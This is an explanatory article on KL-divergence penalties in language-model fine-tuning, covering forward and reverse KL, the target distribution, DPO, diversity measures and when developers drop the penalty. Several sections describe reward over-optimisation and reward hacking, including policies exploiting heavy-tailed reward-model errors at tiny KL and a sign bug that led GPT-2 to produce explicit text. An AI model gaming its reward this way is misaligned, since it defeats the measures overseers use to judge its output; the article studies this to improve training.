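# KL penalties against a reference model in language-model fine-tuning: forward and reverse divergence, and the trade between alignment and diversity

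## Fine-tuning, the reference model and the two directions of KL divergence

Fine-tuning adapts a trained language model to a narrower purpose, such as holding a helpful conversation or solving mathematics problems. One common method scores the model's responses with a reward and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the reference model, a frozen earlier version of itself. They do this mainly to stop the training from exploiting flaws in the reward. They usually measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

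KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so there are two penalties, called reverse and forward. The reverse penalty is the standard choice. According to a widespread account, it pushes a model towards a narrow set of responses, while the forward penalty keeps the responses varied. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, gave this account as their reason for trying other divergences.

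### From pretraining to a reward

A language model takes a prompt, x, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities, so for each prompt the model defines a distribution over all possible responses. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and the fine-tuning literature uses the same word for the model being trained.

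Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage has no reference model, and the resulting model is better at continuing text than at answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. It continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a treaty on plant varieties.

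Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to imitate example responses. It normally uses no reference model, but the model it produces usually becomes the reference for the next stage.

That next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which the SFT model writes pairs of responses, people mark the one they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. The fit assumes that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers then train one copy of the SFT model, the policy, to score well on the reward model, and keep a second copy frozen as the reference.

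Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same penalised objective without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy during training. For each pair, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other, it minimises

−ln σ( β ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the other response. The reference is again the SFT model. When none is available, Rafailov and colleagues first train one on the preferred responses alone.

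Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. The reference, if there is one, is usually the checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts, which can be the pretrained model itself. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows an RLVR run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with no SFT beforehand. The penalty's coefficient was zero, but the software still logged the KL divergence from the reference to track how far the policy had moved.

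### KL divergence on two outcomes

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

D(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the logarithm of p(x)/q(x), averaged over outcomes x drawn from p. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model p gives each a probability of 0.5, and fine-tuning has produced a policy q that gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

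D(p‖q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats,

D(q‖p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The gap widens as the probabilities become more extreme:

| Reference p (A, B) | Policy q (A, B) | D(p‖q), nats | D(q‖p), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.999, 0.001 | 2.761 | 0.685 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | infinite | 0.693 |
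| 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.105 | infinite |

As the policy's probability of producing B approaches zero, D(p‖q) grows without limit, because half of the draws from p are still B and the log ratio for each of them keeps rising. D(q‖p) levels off at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, because draws from q are almost never B. A policy can therefore stop producing half of what the reference model would have produced, and D(q‖p) will rise no higher than that. In the last row, the reference never produces B but the policy sometimes does, which makes D(q‖p) infinite and has little effect on D(p‖q).

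*An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) makes the same point about fitting q to p. Minimising D(p‖q) keeps q above zero wherever p is above zero, which is called zero-avoiding behaviour, while minimising D(q‖p) sets q to zero wherever p is zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that in RLHF, a penalty on D(π‖π_ref) makes any response with zero probability under the reference model unreachable. In practice, language models give every token a nonzero probability, so penalties that would be infinite are instead very large.

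Real responses have hundreds of tokens, and the divergence over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). An average of 0.02 nats per token over 300 tokens adds up to 6 nats, so a KL figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per response.

### The penalised objective

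With the standard penalty, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[D(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response sampled from the policy π, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. E is an average over prompts and sampled responses in the first term, and over prompts alone in the second. The notation π(·|x) means the policy's whole distribution over responses to x, and π_ref(·|x) is the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The target distribution is the policy that would maximise J if training were perfect.

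β is a price in units of reward per nat. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set it to 0.05, with the SFT model as reference. At that price a divergence of 10 nats costs half a point of reward. Doubling every reward and doubling β leaves the best policy unchanged, so values of β from two papers are comparable only if their rewards have the same scale. The letter varies too. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) writes the coefficient as 1/γ, so that a larger γ means a weaker penalty.

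The alternative objective keeps the reward term and swaps the arguments of the penalty, which becomes β E[D(π_ref(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))]; *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets out the two side by side. The swap also changes which model's responses the penalty averages over:

D(π‖π_ref) averages ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses from the policy.

D(π_ref‖π) averages ln[π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)] over responses from the reference model.

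Ordinary reinforcement learning already samples from the policy, so estimating the first penalty takes little extra computation. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the second because its training data are a fixed batch of responses that the reference model generated once at the start.

### Which direction has which name

D(π‖π_ref) is the reverse KL divergence and D(π_ref‖π) is the forward one. In *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, Amos (2026) gives the general rule that forward KL puts the fixed distribution first and reverse KL puts the distribution being optimised first. Wang and colleagues and Lambert use the names in the same way. Lambert describes a KL penalty over the policy's own generations as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. Textbooks call reverse KL mode seeking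 and forward KL mass covering (or mode covering).

Some papers use these terms differently. Tang and Munos start from the standard objective, so they swap the names and call D(π_ref‖π) the "reverse-KL". *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) keeps the usual names but calls the forward direction "zero-forcing", a label most of the literature gives to the reverse. In *CPGD* (2025), "forward KL" means D(π_old‖π), where π_old is the policy from just before the current update. This term limits the size of each training step and does not tie the policy to a reference model.

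SFT is another source of confusion. Lambert derives that minimising its loss is equivalent to minimising a forward KL divergence whose first argument is the distribution of training examples. "SFT is forward KL" is therefore a claim about fitting data, and one can't infer from it what a forward-KL penalty against a reference model would do during reinforcement learning.

The formulas are also easy to misread. In the course slides *Q&A 2*, Lambert discusses distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher. The expression there is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, which looks like forward KL but belongs to the reverse direction because the samples come from the student. Checking which model generated the samples is a safer way to tell the direction than looking at the order of the terms.

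### What diversity means and how researchers measure it

A model's responses can vary within a single prompt or across prompts. Kirk and colleagues measured both kinds of diversity from the same samples, 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured per-input diversity by scoring each set of 16 and averaging the scores, and cross-input diversity by taking one response per prompt and scoring the 500 together. A model that answers each question in only one way can still look varied across questions because the questions differ. Low cross-input diversity suggests that the model repeats stock phrasing or a fixed format regardless of the prompt. Diversity collapse, also called mode collapse, is the loss of variety within a single prompt during fine-tuning.

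The simplest measures of diversity count distinct word sequences. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) counts the different sequences of one to five tokens in a set of responses and divides by the number expected for text of that length. It measures variety in wording, not meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3. On story-writing prompts, the version trained to reason step by step used more varied wording than the pretrained model (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but its stories were more alike in meaning (a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

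That second measure was embedding distance. An encoder turns each response into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs, so zero means all the vectors point in the same direction. The score depends on which differences the encoder captures, and two responses that share a topic and vocabulary can have similar vectors even if they disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, embedding distance for the Olmo reasoning model fell from 0.41 before fine-tuning to 0.09 after. Yet a classifier that labels whether one sentence implies or contradicts another detected more contradiction than implication among the same responses. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinion or inconsistency.

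The Vendi score converts the same pairwise similarities into an effective number of different responses. It takes the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, scaled to sum to one, and computes the exponential of their entropy. Sixteen identical responses score 1, and sixteen wholly dissimilar ones score 16. Eight responses of one kind and eight of an unrelated kind score 2. Fifteen of one kind and one of the other score about 1.26, so a rare alternative raises the score only slightly. When the similarities come from the same encoder as the embedding distance, agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

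Entropy can be measured without an encoder. It is the average of −ln π(y|x) over the policy's responses, and researchers often compute it token by token from the model's own probabilities. But it treats all differences between strings alike, so ten equally likely phrasings of one answer have the same entropy as ten equally likely different answers (ln 10, or 2.3 nats). Token-level entropy also may not reflect the variety of finished text. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the two separately and found that SFT and reward-based training affected them differently.

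For problems with checkable answers, the common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the use of pass@k, with k above 1, as evidence of falling diversity. But pass@k depends on accuracy as well as variety. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores 100%, which is higher than the pass@16 of 97% for a model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every Olmo 3 model that Karouzos and colleagues tested scored between 94% and 97%, although embedding distance was more than three times as high for the pretrained model as for the reasoning model. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* therefore also counts the number of different final answers, including on problems that no sample has yet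 solved.

Wrong answers add to diversity as measured by counting different answers, embedding distance or the Vendi score, so a model that stops making mistakes will look less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues dealt with this by scoring all the responses and then only the correct ones, which is possible only where a program can identify the correct ones. Sampling settings also affect the scores. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and also cut off the least likely ones, so the absolute scores in the two papers can't be compared directly.

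## Why the penalty is used, and when developers drop it

Developers penalise divergence from a reference model because they expect the penalty to keep the text fluent, limit exploitation of an imperfect reward model, stop the policy from settling on a single best response, and preserve skills the model learned earlier. The evidence for these four effects is uneven, and a training recipe may need some of them but not others.

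### From KL control to language models

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises a reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to recurrent neural networks (an older design for modelling sequences) that composed melodies or wrote out the structures of molecules. They trained a network on data, froze one copy, and trained another to maximise

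E[r(y)]/c − D(π‖p),

where p is the frozen network and c does the job of β. For melodies the reward came from rules of music theory, which can't fully capture what makes a tune pleasing. The penalty let the rules correct particular faults while the network kept most of what it had learned from data.

They also tried simply adding ln p(y) to the reward, which favours tokens that the frozen network finds likely. The two versions differ by one term, because

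−D(π‖p) = E[ln p(y)] + H(π),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. Without the entropy term, the best policy always picks the highest-scoring token. With it, the best policy spreads its probability. Jaques and colleagues counted this as an advantage, so an early use of the reverse-KL penalty had diversity among its aims, despite the penalty's later reputation for narrowing outputs.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2 with a KL penalty and a reward model fitted to human choices. They wanted the penalty to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.

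Ziegler and colleagues tested fine-tuning without the penalty, using a classifier's log-odds that a text was positive as the reward. The policy reached an average score of about +8, or a 99.97% probability of being positive, but all the published samples were the same gibberish ("sound flowed instantly easily easily easily"), whatever the prompt. When they replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, the samples differed from one another but were still gibberish. An entropy bonus can therefore counter collapse without protecting fluency. The KL penalty also discourages gibberish because it contains ln π_ref(y), which is very low for such text.

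A coding error in the same project showed that the penalty preserves fluency whatever the reward favours, but is a poor defence against a wrong reward. The error made a training run maximise negative sentiment while the penalty still held the policy close to natural language. Because the instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write such text however innocuous the prompt.

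Without the penalty, whether the best policy collapses onto one response depends on the reward. If a reward model gives every response a different score, the best policy always produces the top-scoring response. With the penalty, the best policy is a distribution over responses, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) interprets as Bayesian inference with the original model as the prior. A pass/fail reward gives all correct responses the same score, so it doesn't favour one correct response over another, although training may still collapse onto one.

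### The adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 ),

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t).

Here KL_t is the current divergence from the reference model, and "clip" limits values to the stated range. Suppose the target is 6 nats, as it was for descriptive writing. At 6.6 nats the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 9 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. Each update can change β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

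This slow response can disrupt training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run that used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a controller that started at β = 0.05. The policy moved far from the original model, the penalty grew until it dominated the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward at a much higher KL, but that reward came from the reward model it was trained on, so it doesn't show that the text was better.

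*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive controller but still discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20, because high values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. According to the RLHF Book, most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty at all. TRL, a popular training library, no longer includes the adaptive controller.

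### Reward over-optimisation

The usual argument for the penalty in RLHF is that a reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy produces text less like that data. Because human labels are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Then they optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

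The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of D(π‖π_ref), and setting the gold score to zero at the start, they fitted

R(d) = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling,

with separate constants a and b for each method. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting level at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

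Best-of-n sampling involves no training. It draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If a response beats a fraction u of the reference model's responses, best-of-n sampling multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that factor over the chosen responses is the KL divergence from the reference model, log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it is 10, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for their sentiment model. The formula assumes that ties are negligible. If the reference model always gave the same response, the true divergence would be zero for any n.

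Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise, so the same KL can reflect different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting the proxy or the gold score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

They also varied the penalty coefficient. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it, much like stopping the training early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality, so they set it to zero in their other experiments. They warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how quickly the policy changes, which slows its drift from the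 starting point even at β = 0. If the finding holds elsewhere, the penalty doesn't produce better text for a given amount of drift. It can still be useful for limiting drift when nobody knows the KL at which the gold score peaks.

DPO builds the reference model into its loss, but this does not prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

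### When a small divergence hides a large error

In the worst case, a policy can severely exploit the reward even when its KL divergence from the reference model is very small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for heavy-tailed reward errors, where the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. For such errors, there is always a policy with arbitrarily high average reward, KL arbitrarily close to zero, and no more real value than the reference model.

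The policy does this by very occasionally producing responses whose reward is far higher than they deserve. In the table, it moves a little probability onto responses whose reward exceeds a threshold t, and the last two columns give the resulting KL divergence for two assumptions about how common such responses are under the reference model.

| Threshold t | Probability moved | Gain in average reward | KL if their share is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL if their share is e^(−t) (light tail) |
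|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | at least 10 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | at least 10 | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. With the light tail, it stays near 10 nats, so a penalty can steer training away from the policy. Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

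Whether this happens in practice is less clear. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored too highly. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have raised the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they doubt that errors are independent of quality, and future reward models could have heavier tails. Bounding the reward prevents this particular failure.

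### The case for chi-squared regularisation

KL is vulnerable here because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref. A response that becomes a million times likelier contributes only 13.8 nats, multiplied by how often the policy gives it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratio itself:

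D_χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ_y π_ref(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]².

The argument applies to training on a fixed set of preference pairs sampled from the reference model. A reward model fitted to those pairs is accurate, on average, for the reference model's responses. The chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference model bounds how much larger the reward model's error can be on the policy's responses, and KL gives no comparable guarantee.

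If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a rare response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely. Adding a chi-squared term lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO. It replaces ln z, where z = π/π_ref, with z + ln z and clips the result. Huang and colleagues kept the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation.

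One of their examples has four possible responses. The reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time, each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time, and a worthless response otherwise. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, and the reward model has to learn which is which from preference pairs. About 13% of the time, a set of 100 pairs contains neither rare response, which leaves the reward model with no data to tell them apart. Suppose it ranks them the wrong way round and β is 0.1. The KL-penalised policy then gives the bad rare response 60% of the time, and its true average reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255. The policy with the chi-squared term gives that response 3% of the time and averages 0.47.

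Huang and colleagues built this example to expose the weakness of KL, so it is little guide to how often the problem arises. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) provides some experimental support, comparing the two divergences in benchmark environments designed for studying reward hacking. Chi-squared regularisation often led to a higher true reward and was less sensitive to the choice of coefficient.

### Recipes that set β to zero

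The main argument for the penalty is weaker when rewards are verifiable. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, became a template for training without it. The recipe builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt and normally includes a KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that the restriction is unnecessary because training a model to write long chains of reasoning can take it far from where it started.

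A penalty might get in the way, but that doesn't show that drift would be harmless. The choice of reward is a better argument for dropping the penalty. *DAPO* awards +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, so there is no reward model to exploit, and a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, though a faulty checker could still reward bad answers. Removing the penalty also saves the compute needed to run the reference model on every response.

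The recipe raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%. The published breakdown lists gains from five other changes but has no entry for removing the penalty, so these results don't show whether removing it helped. Other projects dropped the penalty anyway, including *UloRL* (2025) and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026).

By 2026, developers were also dropping the penalty for models that use tools over many steps. The RLHF Book reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. But *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites large-scale recipes both with and without the penalty, including DeepSeek-R1, which kept it.

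Without a penalty, clipping still limits each update, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can drift from its starting point over many updates. *DAPO* compares a token's new probability with its probability under the policy that generated the current batch, and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.28. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to about 1.28% in one round. The next round starts from the new value, so 19 such rounds would be enough to take the token to near certainty.

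Sampling from the policy itself also helps keep it close to the original model, because training can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces. This helps the model retain earlier skills, and the case for using a penalty for that purpose is weak. OpenAI added ordinary pretraining updates to InstructGPT's KL-penalised training to repair lost performance on public benchmarks, which suggests that the penalty was not enough. Later work found that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original even without a penalty, so the model forgets less.

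Long tasks with tools create a different problem, because the training data can stop matching the policy that developers are updating. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and parts of a long response may come from an older version of the policy. In recent recipes, developers ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between generation and training. This limits the policy's distance from the model that generated the data, but not its distance from the original model.

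### Evidence from 2026 for and against

Mittal and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training on the reward alone was stable. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 66.9% on the MATH-500 benchmark at its final checkpoint, and picking an earlier checkpoint would not have raised the score. When they added a KL penalty, smaller values of β gave better and more stable results. But they allowed the reference to be a sharpened version of the starting model, so this comparison applies only partly to the standard penalty.

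Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, got a different result with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model that Mittal and colleagues had also used. They trained it with PPO on dialogue, scored by a reward model, and on programming problems, scored by compiling and testing the code. Without a constraint, the reward improved and then dropped suddenly while the KL divergence spiked. A standard KL penalty prevented the collapse, but the reward levelled off early. The programming reward was verifiable, so a verifiable reward does not by itself make unpenalised training safe.

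Their alternative has the reference model edit the policy's response, correcting only what is wrong. The policy then trains on the corrected version if that version earns a higher reward. Good responses come back almost unchanged, so the constraint mainly affects flawed ones. Under this method, the reward kept rising even as the KL grew. On four programming benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 30.8% higher on average, in relative terms, than one trained with DAPO.

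The two sets of experiments differ in task, algorithm and training length, so they don't settle when a penalty is needed. Mittal and colleagues always trained on fresh samples from the current policy, which may have made their runs more stable. TMax is a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. According to the RLHF Book, its developers found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0 for the final version.

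## What the reverse-KL penalty asks the model to become

The penalised objective has a single best policy, called the target distribution, which is given by an exact formula. The formula depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, so it shows how varied a perfectly trained model's outputs would be, regardless of the training algorithm.

### Deriving the target distribution

The objective averages over prompts, and a policy can have a different distribution for each one, so it is enough to find the best distribution for a single prompt. Write π(y) for π(y|x) and R(y) for r(x, y). The reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one average:

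J(π) = E[ R(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ].

Because R(y) equals β ln e^(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β E[ ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β)) ) ].

This would be a KL divergence if the weights π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) summed to one. They generally don't, so let Z be their sum over all possible responses. Dividing by Z turns them into a distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

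and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when the policy equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the target distribution, and β ln Z is the highest score any policy can reach. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix and credit the result to earlier work.

The objective involves two reverse KL divergences. The penalty is D(π‖π_ref), the divergence from the reference model. Maximising the whole objective minimises D(π‖π*), the divergence from the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) notes that the gradients of the objective and of D(π‖π*) also agree up to a constant factor, so penalised training fits the policy to π*.

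Fitting is necessary because nobody can compute Z directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^1500 possible responses of 300 tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The reference model generates A with probability 0.30, B with 0.02 and C with 0.68.

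At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of each correct response by e^10, or about 22,026, and leaves C's weight unchanged. The weights become 6,608 for A, 441 for B and 0.68 for C. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the third row below.

| β | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.526 | 0.035 | 0.439 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.871 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.937 | 0.063 | 0.0001 | 15 |
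| approaching 0 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0 | 15 |

Lowering β pushes the probability of the wrong response toward zero, but A stays 15 times as likely as B. As β approaches zero, the target becomes the reference model's distribution restricted to correct responses. Repeatedly sampling from the reference model and keeping the first correct response would give the same distribution.

### The reference model as a prior

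The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π_ref as the prior and e^(R/β) as the likelihood. The target is then the posterior, the reference model updated on the evidence from the reward.

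e^(R/β) can be a probability only if the rewards are zero or negative. We can make them so by subtracting the same constant from every reward, which doesn't change the target. In the example, subtracting 1 gives A and B a reward of 0 and C a reward of −1. At β = 1 the likelihoods are 1, 1 and 0.368. Multiplying them by the prior gives 0.30, 0.02 and 0.250, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the first row of the table.

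On this reading, β sets how strongly the evidence counts. Dividing the objective by β gives a lower bound on ln Z, the log-probability of the evidence. Variational inference maximises this same bound when it approximates a posterior. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty turns reward maximisation into inference, which in their view explains how penalised training keeps the original model's fluency and diversity.

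GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, as their title suggests. The two groups differ mainly in how strong they take the evidence to be. A posterior stays close to its prior when the evidence is weak and concentrates when the evidence is strong. At β = 0.001, a reward lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000. The choice of β determines which outcome occurs, but Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters.

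They also consider whether variety matters when a user wants only the best translation or summary. They answer that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that methods that compare many samples often beat choosing the single most likely output. These are good reasons to want a spread of responses, but they don't show that the reference model's proportions are the right ones.

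### How DPO follows from the target

DPO comes from solving the same formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(y) = β ln[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z.

Z is still impossible to compute, but the preference model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β ln Z is the same in both. It cancels, leaving the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as

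σ( β ln[π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)] − β ln[π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂)] ).

Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the policy they are training and choose the policy that makes the recorded preferences most likely. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, with y₁ as the preferred response. If the preference model is right, the data are plentiful and the optimisation is perfect, DPO has the same target as training against a reward model with a reverse-KL penalty, including the same fixed ratio between the probabilities of equally good responses.

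In the example at β = 1, β ln(π*/π_ref) is ln(0.526/0.30) = 0.562 for A and ln(0.439/0.68) = −0.438 for C. The difference is 1, the true reward gap. Each value is 0.438 below the true reward because it leaves out β ln Z. The omission doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every response's reward changes neither people's predicted preferences nor the target.

The equivalence can fail to protect the policy when one response always wins. A reward gap of 1 implies that people prefer A to C 73% of the time. If each pair instead contains a correct and an incorrect answer, and the correct one always wins, only an infinite reward gap fits the data. The DPO target then gives the incorrect answer zero probability, whatever the value of β. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* raises this as a problem for mathematics, where correct and incorrect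 solutions share many tokens and heavy penalties on the incorrect ones can damage the whole model. Reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0 has a finite reward gap, so C keeps a probability of 0.439 at β = 1.

### Comparing two responses

Z also cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities. For any y₁ and y₂,

ln[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β.

GX-Chen and colleagues use this equation to work out when a target can contain several good responses.

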